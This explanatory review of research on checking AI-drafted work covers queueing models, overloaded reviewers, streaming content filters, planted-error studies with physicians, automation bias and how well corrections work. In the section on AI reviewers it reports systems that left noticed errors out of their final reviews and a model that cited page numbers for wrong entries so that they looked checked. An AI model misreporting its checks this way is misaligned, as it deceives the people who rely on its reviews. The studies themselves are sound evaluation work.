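In the paper's example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation (c₀² = 0.10). With AI, every task needs half an hour of review and 15% of tasks come back for rework. The average time falls to 51 minutes, but the variation rises (c₁² = 1.25), so the left side of the condition is about 2.05. If tasks arrive at half the rate the team could handle by hand, the right side is 1.59, and AI raises the mean wait from 33 minutes to 42. At 90% of that rate, the right side is 3.25, and AI cuts the mean wait from almost five hours to a little over three. AI shortens the wait when tasks arrive at more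 than 76% of that rate.

These waits exclude the time spent on the task itself, which AI has shortened by 9 minutes. At half capacity, the longer wait cancels out this saving, and a task takes about 93 minutes from arrival to completion with or without AI. Whatever the workload in the example, AI delays the average task's completion by about a minute at most. The variance wedge is therefore a reason to doubt that shorter average task times will shorten the queue, but weaker evidence that AI will make work finish later. The delay could be larger if rework were rarer but took longer.

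The model also covers a team that has more work than it can do by hand. If tasks arrive 5% faster than the team in the example can handle them by hand, it has to send at least 32% of them through the AI route to stop the queue from growing indefinitely. If they arrive at more than 118% of its manual capacity, the queue keeps growing even if every task goes through the AI route. However quickly the system drafts, it relieves the team only if review and expected rework together take less time than doing the task by hand.

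Bartolucci and Vivo chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not fit them to a particular team. To apply the condition, an organisation would need to track each task after release and record any further time spent on it. The spread of AI-assisted task times is the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on rare, time-consuming failures that may not occur during a short trial. The model also assumes that errors remaining after a long review take as much time to fix as those remaining after a short one. If reviewers tend to find the worst errors first, careful review would make rework shorter as well as rarer, and the variance wedge would be smaller.

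### Why an overloaded reviewer checks less

So far the reviewer has spent the same effort however long the queue is. Bartolucci and Vivo also consider a reviewer who glances at each draft, judges from signs such as vague citations or missing calculations how likely it is to contain an error, and then decides how long to read. Time spent on one draft delays every draft behind it, and the delay grows as the team nears capacity. At 9 drafts an hour in the earlier example, one additional draft waits 54 minutes and adds a total of about nine hours to the waits of other drafts, compared with about two hours at 8 drafts an hour.

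The reviewer weighs that delay against the cost of an escaped error. If κ is the average time needed to find an error, as in Lijo's model of checking time, the reviewer should check a draft only when its chance of containing an error is above

θκ/K

Here K is the loss from an escaped error and θ (theta) is the loss from using a minute of the reviewer's time. Lijo's threshold has the same form with θ equal to 1, because that model has no queue. If the delay to waiting drafts makes each minute of reading as bad as losing ten minutes of work, θ is 10 and the 0.85% threshold in the earlier example becomes 8.5%.

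In a numerical example, Bartolucci and Vivo keep the number of drafts the same but make risky ones more common. The reviewer has more drafts worth checking, so the queue gets longer and time spent on one draft delays more of the others. The threshold, the risk of error below which the reviewer passes a draft unread, rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. Drafts with a one-in-four chance of error now pass unread. Checked drafts also get worse, because the reviewer stops reading each one when its remaining risk falls to the threshold, so a draft can pass review with almost a one-in-three chance of containing an error.

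In this model, a reviewer who rubber-stamps drafts, passing them unread, is neither lazy nor prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, though managers may blame either. Telling the reviewer to be more careful would lengthen the queue, while hiring a second reviewer or sending fewer drafts would lower the threshold. The model can't show how much real rubber-stamping is caused by workload. It also assumes that the reviewer's glance is informative and takes no time, which is doubtful for AI text, where an invented citation can look as precise as a real one.

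The model leaves out a limit on the argument for skipping checks. Bartolucci and Vivo keep K fixed as the queue grows, but if corrections return to the same team, a long queue makes the time spent on rework matter more too. In their example, rework takes three times as long as the average search for an error. If a draft has more than a one-in-three chance of containing an error, starting to read it saves the team more time than it uses, however long the queue is, so a reviewer who skips such drafts to catch up will fall further behind.

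Busy periods often bring harder work as well as more of it, such as urgent legal reviews or end-of-quarter reports. The reviewer then raises the threshold just when more drafts need checking. The equations can also have several solutions, so the same team might settle into either a short queue with thorough checking or a long queue with little checking. Bartolucci and Vivo report the least congested solution, so their example is fairly optimistic.

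### When volume outgrows the reviewers

If drafts keep arriving faster than reviewers can read them, the organisation cannot go on checking them all. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share of output that it can check:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × V/(hG)

m is the share of checking that software can do at any volume, V is the reviewing time available, G is the number of outputs, and h is the human time needed to check each output that software can't. The share of output checked cannot exceed 1. Suppose that software handles 20% of the checking and the reviewers have time for half of the rest. The organisation can then check 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 of its output. If volume doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

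The number of unchecked outputs grows much faster than the volume. Before the increase, 40 out of 100 outputs went unchecked. After it, 120 out of 200 go unchecked, three times as many, although the reviewers are working as hard as before. If software could do all of the checking, m would be 1 and the extra volume would make no difference.

Gan's formula counts the outputs that get checked, whatever the check finds. It doesn't specify what happens to the rest, which an organisation can release unchecked, hold in a growing queue or throw away. An organisation can also limit how much text needs review, as Scroll does.

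Organisations can also respond by finding more reviewers or by asking less of each review. Gan reports figures from ICLR, a machine-learning conference where researchers review one another's papers. Submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, and the number of reviews per paper has stayed near four since 2021. From 2025, the conference required every submission to have an author registered to review, so it increased V along with G. But the average length of a review fell from a peak of 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026. Reviewers' average confidence in their judgements, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.77 to 3.62, with most of that fall happening by 2023.

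The figures are consistent with the number of reviews not falling while the effort put into each one does. They are weak evidence of this, since a shorter review may be just as good, and Gan presents them as one case, not a test of cause. The papers reviewed were also researchers' own submissions, not drafts from an organisation's AI system.

### Filters that hold or withdraw a chatbot's reply

Software filters can also check output before or after its release, but the delays last seconds. A chatbot produces its reply a few words at a time, and the company running it can *stream* the words to the user as they appear. A filter can hold the words until it has screened them, or let them through and flag problems afterwards.

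AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both modes in Amazon's cloud service. By default, the filter scans each piece of the reply before the user receives it. In the other mode, the user gets each piece immediately while the filter scans in the background, and when it finds a problem, it blocks only the pieces that follow. That mode cannot mask sensitive information, such as phone numbers.

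Microsoft also holds the text by default. If a customer chooses to release it before checking, the filter flags a problem within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words) of the offending passage, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. The filter then stops the reply, but the customer's application has to erase the text already on the screen, which a user may have read or copied by then. Microsoft recommends holding the text for public-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests releasing it first for internal programming tools and creative-writing assistants.

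By contrast, NVIDIA's filtering software checks the whole reply before the user sees any of it, unless the developer turns on streaming, as NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* describes. With streaming on, the software by default sends the text first and checks it afterwards in chunks of 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* explains how to have the software check each chunk before sending it, so that users never see blocked text.

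Most of the delay from holding text comes from waiting for enough of it to check. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 200-token chunk takes four seconds to fill, and a full reply of 1,000 tokens takes 20. The check itself can be much faster. Microsoft estimates that its filters add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run. Smaller chunks reach the user sooner, but NVIDIA warns that the filter may then miss a problem that spans two of them. To reduce this risk, NVIDIA's software checks the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk again with each new one. NVIDIA recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for detecting hallucinations.

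Volume constrains these filters less than it constrains human reviewers, because companies can add computers much more easily than editors. But the filters mainly look for hateful, violent or sexual text, copyrighted passages and personal data. Microsoft also offers an optional check for statements that the source documents don't support, which is closer to what a human reviewer of a news summary or clinical note does. The product pages give timings but no detection rates or rates of false blocks, so a developer can't tell from them whether holding the text is worth the wait.

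Even in the default mode, the user receives the reply unfiltered if Microsoft's filter is down or cannot finish in time, according to the company's *Content filtering overview*. The service attaches an error message to the reply, and Microsoft advises developers to have their applications check for it.

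## Experiments on how many errors reviewers catch

To apply the break-even rule, an organisation needs a detection rate, which it can't calculate from its own records because they leave out the errors that everyone missed. In a *planted-error experiment*, researchers put known errors into drafts and count how many of them reviewers catch.

### Clinicians checking AI drafts

In an experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician received 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible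 blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four flawed drafts. Each error got past at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four. Checking is therefore less valuable than in the earlier examples, which assumed that reviewers catch half of errors rather than a third. If 5% of drafts contain an error and finding one early saves 600 minutes, a check is worth 10 minutes instead of 15.

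Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one physician in five edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that takes edits as a sign of careful checking would have counted those physicians as careful. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many of the four mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. A physician who didn't know the vaccination guidance had changed might have given the same outdated advice without an AI draft.

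*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that did have a comparison group. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians had sound recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

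Physicians given sound advice in all six cases put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those given wrong advice in three of the six. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the second group put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. That is much better than one-third, but these physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, had trained for the purpose and were solving a problem, whereas the physicians in Baltimore and Washington were approving a finished text.

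Physicians may also catch more errors when the errors are obvious. *For the record*, a review of research on voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition software often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, while a language model's mistakes usually read smoothly. According to the review, omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

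### Three different reasons for missing errors

Psychologists have identified several ways a conscientious person can overlook an error. Automation bias depends on what the machine suggests. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*, and their detection rate falls the longer they check, which is called *reviewer fatigue*. Each of the three can occur without the other two.

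#### Automation bias

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it missed about 40% of those events, while students without an aid missed about 3%. Many students also followed the aid when it gave a wrong instruction, even though gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

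*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found a similar effect among radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms to a standard category, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
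|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was correct, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well, so an organisation that looked only at those cases would see no reason to prefer an experienced reviewer. Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of those mammograms.

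The gap between the columns may overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, since some radiologists would have misread the same mammograms without any advice. The Pakistani trial has the same limitation. Its comparison group had good advice instead of none, so part of the difference between the groups may come from the benefit of good advice and not the harm of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline. Compared with that baseline, correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and incorrect advice made them significantly worse.

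The same review links automation bias to difficulty verifying an AI system's answers. Having the system explain its answers doesn't reliably help, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong answer more.

#### The low-prevalence effect

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Participants searched cluttered images for a tool, without machine advice. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

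Searchers still missed fewer targets overall when targets were rarer. In 1,000 images, they would miss 35 of 500 tools in the first condition and 3 of 10 in the second. Similarly, readers can be better off with a more accurate drafting system even if its reviewers become less observant. But each check is then worth less, because there are fewer errors to find and the reviewer finds a smaller share of them. The break-even rule depends on the detection rate at the organisation's actual error rate, which a test with many planted errors may overstate.

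In Biro and colleagues' experiment, 22% of the drafts contained an error. If a system in actual use makes mistakes in only 1% of its replies, physicians may well find fewer than a third of them. The size of the drop in detection is uncertain, because reading a medical message is very different from scanning a picture.

#### Reviewer fatigue

Norman Mackworth studied fatigue in the 1940s, after the British air force found that radar operators were missing signals. For two hours, his volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps and reported whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later half-hour. The double jumps were equally common throughout, so a change in their frequency can't explain why the volunteers missed more of them.

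Mackworth's task was far more monotonous than reading drafts, so his half-hour figure is not a safe guide to how long an editor can work without a break. His experiment does show how to measure fatigue separately, by keeping the error rate constant and comparing early items with late ones.

Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That is possible, but a session of 18 drafts is short, and four errors among them are not especially rare. To find the cause, researchers would have to vary the share of flawed drafts or their position in the session. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Breaks may help a tired reviewer but do nothing about automation bias, which might be better addressed by having the physician form a view of the case before seeing the draft.

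### Two conflicting results on long sessions

Two studies from April 2026 seem to disagree about whether people get worse at judging AI text during a session. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, had people rate whether short news texts were written by a person or a machine and whether the news was real or fake. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, when participants increasingly chose "fake". Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, showed judges pairs of opinion pieces and asked which one a human had written. Their choices hardly changed between the first, middle and last third of a session.

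Both results could be true, because Tabach's sessions were much shorter. The 251 judges assessed 1,999 pairs, about eight each, so they would have stopped long before a decline at 30 could appear.

The decline itself is also doubtful. Three-quarters of Loth and colleagues' participants judged 22 texts or fewer, so any result beyond 30 texts comes from a minority who chose to continue. The paper reports no statistical test of the decline, and its totals are inconsistent. It reports that 1,054 participants each judged at least five texts, which would be at least 5,270 judgments, but it counts only 2,318.

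Neither study provides much evidence about checking for errors. A clinician can compare a dose in a note with the prescription, but a reader who wonders whether a machine wrote an article has nothing to compare it with. Loth and colleagues' participants did no better than chance at recognising machine-written text, so fatigue could hardly make them less accurate. Tabach's question had no right answer, because both writers in each pair had used the same chatbot or been free to use it, and differed only in that one had been warned about AI-detection software. The "accuracy" in that study is the share of judges who picked the unwarned writer, which stayed at about 46%.

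A better test of fatigue would spread planted errors evenly over a normal day's drafts. It would also record how long the reviewer spent on each draft, since tired reviewers may catch just as many errors by slowing down.

### Showing reviewers where to look

An organisation can also change what reviewers see. In an experiment published early in the spread of ChatGPT, researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested coloured highlighting on Accenture research staff. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) gives the number of participants as 140. Each participant wrote two executive summaries of company profiles and could use as much of ChatGPT's draft as they liked. They had 70 hours to submit both.

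MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment that used three colours to mark ChatGPT's drafts. Orange marked statements that might be untrue. Blue marked information that ChatGPT had left out, listed below the draft. Purple marked text that was probably correct because it matched the prompt and other sources. One group saw all three colours, a second saw only orange and blue, and a third saw a draft with no colours.

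| Highlighting | Omissions found | Extra time, first task | Extra time, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | – | – |
| Errors and omissions | 54% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Errors, omissions and probably correct text | 48% | 43% | 61% |

At those rates, a task that took an hour without highlighting would take 86 or 97 minutes with all three colours. The purple marks seem to have taken a lot of time without helping anyone find omissions. The simpler highlighting may also have taken extra time, because "not significant" means only that the researchers couldn't distinguish any increase from chance.

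Highlighting helped more with omissions than with false statements. The group without it missed 31% more errors than the highlighted groups in the omissions task, but only 10% more in the false statements task. The article doesn't give the corresponding detection rates.

Readers with highlighting still overlooked about half of the omissions, even though the tool was designed to list them directly below the draft. They may have judged some of the missing information unimportant. In the final summaries, 60% to 80% of the content was identical to ChatGPT's.

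The highlights came partly from people and partly from software, to simulate a tool that Accenture might build. A real tool would miss some errors and mark some correct sentences, and reviewers who relied on it might stop reading the unmarked text. The experiment is best read as an estimate of what fairly good highlighting could do.

One group found three times as many omissions as another, yet all three groups gave nearly the same answers when the researchers asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* reports the researchers' interpretation that people overestimate their ability to spot AI errors.

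#### How long the answer is

The length of a draft may also affect how well people check it. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) reported an experiment with 24 people from finance, healthcare, consulting and other fields. Each read 15 ChatGPT answers to questions from a standard reasoning test and judged whether each answer was correct. In seven of the answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion to a wrong one and left the reasoning above it intact, so an attentive reader could have noticed that the conclusion didn't follow.

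Friedman and colleagues estimated how often people correctly judged right and wrong answers at each length. Subtracting their figures for right answers from 100% gives the share of right answers that people rejected, which corresponds to a rate of false blocks.

| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% |
| Medium | 54% | 19% |
| Long | 31% | 21% |

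People rejected correct short answers at least as often as wrong ones. Their check would have been useless for deciding which answers to release, because an answer that failed it was no more likely to be wrong than one that passed. Someone who saw only the 25% figure might have thought the check weak but worth having.

The apparent advantage of medium-length answers is much less certain. The researchers' 95% confidence intervals are 36% to 71% for medium answers and 17% to 49% for long ones. The study used only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, each to a different question, so the errors in the medium-length ones may have been easier to catch. The answers were also all short by office standards, at 42 to 150 words. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would need to show different people short and long versions of the same wrong answer.

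### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer can check too little even though it doesn't get tired. Lijo tested a reviewing model on AI-written briefs that each contained nine financial figures, which the model could look up in company filings. Lijo told the model to count each look-up as 3 minutes and each error it missed as 10 hours, and gave it an error rate for the system that had drafted the briefs.

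In one set of 40 briefs, 12 (30%) contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew this error rate, it caught all 12. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs and let wrong figures through in nine (22.5% of the set), so its detection rate fell from 100% to 25%.

Given its instructions, the reviewer behaved sensibly. A full check took 27 minutes, and at an error rate of 3% the expected loss from skipping it was only 18 minutes. At the true error rate, the expected loss was 180 minutes. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that revealed it, so it missed errors only when it didn't look up such a line. In the mammogram experiment, by contrast, the radiologists had the evidence in front of them and still gave the wrong rating.

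Warning the reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 briefs, the reviewer remarked that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing, and wrong figures remained in seven. An organisation with a reviewer like this would do better to require it to look up every figure than to tell it to be sceptical. However, Lijo tested only one model and had written the costs into its instructions.

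AI reviewers can catch more errors when told what to check. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 machine-learning papers and asked two models to review them. Each error contradicted something elsewhere in the paper, such as a figure in the abstract that didn't match the results. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to compare the numbers and descriptions across the paper.

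The better instruction nearly doubled the detection rate, but the models still missed 78% of the errors. The models were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, which are well behind current ones. Half of the reviews they wrote from text alone described figures they had never received, and they found fewer errors when given the figures.

Newer systems do much better. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested 11 systems and settings on the papers between March and June 2026. The weakest found 30 errors and the best, a version of GPT-5.5, found 71, at about $0.30 a paper. Together, the systems found 93. Running the same model three times didn't reveal more errors, but adding a different model did, so an organisation that can afford two AI reviewers should probably use two different models.

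The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the study's preregistration details and the statement that its authors had reported every measure they took. People also missed most omissions in the highlighting experiment, finding only 17% without help. Checking a document against a list of required contents would be more likely to reveal a missing item than another general reading.

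The best system wrote 512 comments to find its 71 errors, so an editor would have had to read about seven comments for each planted error it found. Litvak didn't check how many of the other comments were justified, and some probably pointed to real flaws in the original papers. If most were false alarms, sorting them out could take longer than the check saved.

AI reviewers can also leave out errors they have noticed, or make wrong entries look as if they had been checked. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several systems on 115 papers with one planted error each. The best system found 27% of the errors, and it had noted some of the others in its working log but left them out of the final review. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), a model checked a table of data taken from research documents. It approved nine of ten wrong publication dates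 and missed all 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped. It also cited page numbers as the source of wrong entries, which could persuade a human colleague that somebody had already checked them.

Even among the tests on research papers, detection rates ranged from 12% to 71%, but those tests used different models, papers and errors. The choice of errors alone can make a large difference. Litvak discarded an early set because the models found nearly all of them, then wrote harder ones. The instructions matter too. When Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, had AI models judge possible errors in clinical notes, changing only the instruction raised the share they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. An organisation therefore can't rely on a detection rate from someone else's test. It has to test its own reviewer by planting errors in its own kind of document and using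 the instructions it intends to use.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

In Biro and colleagues' simulation, a missed blood clot could not hurt a patient or lead to a complaint. A physician who is liable for the reply has more reason to read it carefully, so the detection rate in practice could be higher than one-third. But working physicians answer messages between appointments and may have less time than the volunteers did. The experiments don't measure which effect is larger.

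The volunteers also didn't know the patients. A doctor who has treated a child for years may notice that a draft has overlooked the child's diabetes, and a clinician who has just finished a visit may remember a symptom that the note leaves out. Laboratory results probably understate how many errors such reviewers can catch, particularly omissions. They better reflect the work of someone with no independent knowledge of the subject, such as an editor checking a summary of another reporter's story. A lawyer checking citations, by contrast, can discover that a case doesn't exist by looking it up, even without prior knowledge.

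Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people read 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into research papers and judged that 34% didn't fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences. A reviewer could notice the poor fit without understanding the error. Planted errors may also differ in kind from real ones. Litvak spread the planted errors evenly over many categories, but nobody knows how common each category is in published papers.

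Experimenters also plant far more errors than a good drafting system makes. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' experiment, 47% of the answers in Friedman and colleagues' and half of the cases for one group in the Pakistani trial. Lijo had hoped to compare the planted errors with the drafting model's own, but the model made none in 140 briefs.

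## Studies of how much a correction repairs

An organisation that releases drafts unchecked relies on later corrections to undo the errors. Someone has to notice the error, and someone has to change the text or attach a notice. The people who read the faulty version then have to learn of the change, and stop relying on the error or reverse what they did because of it. If any of these steps fails, the correction does nothing for those readers, though a changed text still protects later ones.

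Most laboratory experiments test only the final step, because the researchers make sure that every participant sees the correction.

### Relying on information that one knows is wrong

People often keep using information after learning that someone has withdrawn it, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow's original 1988 experiment used a series of reports about a warehouse fire. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, repeated it with 64 students.

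Each student read 13 short messages about the fire. For two of the three groups, the fifth message reported that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. A later message stated that the closet had been empty. One group read this correction immediately and the other near the end. The control group read from the start that the closet was empty. The students then answered questions such as what might have caused the toxic fumes.

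The control group made an average of 1.0 references to paint or gas cylinders, compared with 3.5 in the group that read the correction immediately and 2.7 in the group that read it late. Yet 91% of the students in the immediate group and all of those in the late group remembered the correction. They still used paint and gas cylinders to explain the fire, although they knew that the closet had been empty. The immediate correction worked no better than the late one, but *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* reports that timing has mattered in some other experiments.

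Every group that read about the paint also received a correction, so the experiment shows that some of the error's influence remained, but not how much the correction removed.

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested the explanation that readers build a mental account of an event and don't fully revise it after a retraction, partly because removing a cause would leave a gap. The 435 participants read a fictitious news report that blamed an event on one cause and later withdrew the claim. Both the claim and the retraction had more influence when they came from a credible source, mainly because credibility changed the reader's account of the event. When readers learned who the source was only after reading the statement, the source's credibility made no difference. A trusted newspaper's errors may therefore be harder to correct than a blogger's,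 but its corrections should also work better.

Earlier experiments that Hey and colleagues review found a weaker continued influence effect when the retraction supplied another explanation, though some influence often remained. So a correction that replaces a wrong tariff date with the right one will probably work better than a notice that only withdraws the claim. Repeating the mistake in the correction may also help, and a notice that an article "has been updated" doesn't do this. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* found the continued influence effect with new fictional news stories, but the effect was significantly smaller when readers were explicitly reminded of the original error.

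Three experiments in *Did he or didn't he?* found mixed evidence that an accusation against a man, such as having an affair with a friend's wife, still affected people's impressions of him after it was retracted.

Retractions also seem harder to process than other information. In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) found that people changed their beliefs less after a retraction than after new information that should have had the same effect. People also took longer to respond and made less accurate judgments after retractions.

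### Corrections reduce false beliefs without erasing them

Corrections look much more effective in other experiments. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed containing a report from the Canadian broadcaster CBC that a Canadian had become an executioner for the Islamic State. After a second feed, 63.3% of participants who saw no correction thought the claim was accurate, compared with 19.0% of those who saw CBC retract the story and 53.2% of those who saw an outsider question it.

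People can also give up false beliefs that an AI system has argued them into. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had a chatbot argue for a conspiracy theory in conversations with participants. They then told the participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second copy of the model rebutted each false claim. Belief in the theory fell 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. But few publishers could give each misled reader a personal rebuttal.

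These results are compatible with the warehouse experiment because they use a different comparison group. A *correction effect* is the difference between people who saw the error and its correction and people who saw only the error. A *persistence effect* is the difference between people who saw both and people who never saw the error. If a correction removes half of a false belief, both effects will appear.

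Confusion between the two led to a public dispute. In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, on corrections of false claims about science. They concluded that such corrections were, on average, unsuccessful. The average effect was d = 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary.

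Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average mixed the two effects. The meta-analysis had counted correction as positive and persistence as negative, so they largely cancelled out. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, gives the analogy of a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would suggest that the diet had no effect.

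When Simmons analysed the two sets of results separately, the correction effect was d = 0.48 and the persistence effect was d = −0.39. *Reply to* (Chan and Albarracín, 2025) gives a correction effect of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who saw the correction believe the claim less than the average person who didn't. An earlier meta-analysis led by Chan found much larger correction effects, between 1.14 and 1.33.

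The two effects are similar in size, which is consistent with a correction removing roughly half of a false belief. This estimate is rough, because only 28% of the experiments measured both effects and the underlying studies differ so much that Simmons advises against citing either average. Chan and Albarracín also found signs that researchers tend not to publish studies in which corrections fail or false beliefs hardly persist, so the published studies may exaggerate both effects.

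The wording of the question may explain some of the difference between experiments. Freitag and colleagues asked whether the claim was accurate, while Johnson and Seifert asked what could have caused the fumes and counted how often students mentioned the paint. A doctor might likewise correctly say that a colleague had removed a diagnosis from a note, but still use that diagnosis to explain a new symptom.

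Most of these measurements were also taken within minutes of the correction. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people in total. Fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but most of the effect faded within two weeks. Reminders made it last significantly longer.

### How many people see the correction

Outside the laboratory, most people may never see a correction. Before their main experiment, Freitag and colleagues asked 253 Americans about a prominent New York Times retraction from the previous year, which was the basis for the CBC example. Only six (2.4%) could name the newspaper and pick out the topic. Many of the others had probably never heard the original story, so the figure understates the share of its audience that learned of the retraction. But it shows that even a prominent retraction can get little attention.

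The social network X provides better data because it publishes each post's view and repost counts. Under its Community Notes programme, volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X displays a note only if enough raters find it helpful.

People notice many of these errors quickly. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.3% of the misleading posts it studied received a fact-checking comment within two hours. All of those posts later received a Community Note, however, so the sample left out errors that nobody noticed. Fact-checking comments are also an unreliable sign that a post is misleading. By the time a note was typically written, posts that later displayed one had an average of 70 such comments, but posts for which nobody had requested or written a note still had nearly nine.

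A visible note takes much longer to appear. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reviews research that found an average delay of 24.29 hours, and ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reports a median of more than 15 hours. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10% of the widely shared false claims that ISD sampled received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours.

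Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated how a note changes the spread of a post:

| | Reduction after the note appears | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

Dividing the second column by the first gives a rough estimate of how much of the spread was still to come when the note appeared. For reposts, 11.6/46.1 is about a quarter, so roughly three-quarters had already happened. For views, about 59% had already happened. After allowing for the views that the note prevented, a little over a third of the views a post receives come with the note attached. Everyone else sees only the error, unless they return to the post or hear about the note elsewhere.

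Many misleading posts never get a note. Slaughter and colleagues found that X displayed a note on only 16.9% of the posts for which somebody had proposed one. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) cites a figure of about 11.5% for the share of proposed notes that X publishes. This share is lower partly because one post can attract several proposed notes.

These low shares help explain two findings that seem to conflict. In X's pilot tests, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. Yet *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts after the programme began. If notes cut reposts by 11.6% over a post's life but appear on only 16.9% of flagged posts, and all flagged posts are equally popular, total reposts of flagged posts fall by about 2%. A study of the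 whole platform could easily miss an effect that small.

A newsroom can amend its own article without waiting for volunteers to agree, so its delays may be much shorter. But news also gets many of its readers early, so a correction a day later may come too late for most readers. A lawyer can correct a brief more easily, because the lawyer knows who the court and the other side are and can tell them directly.

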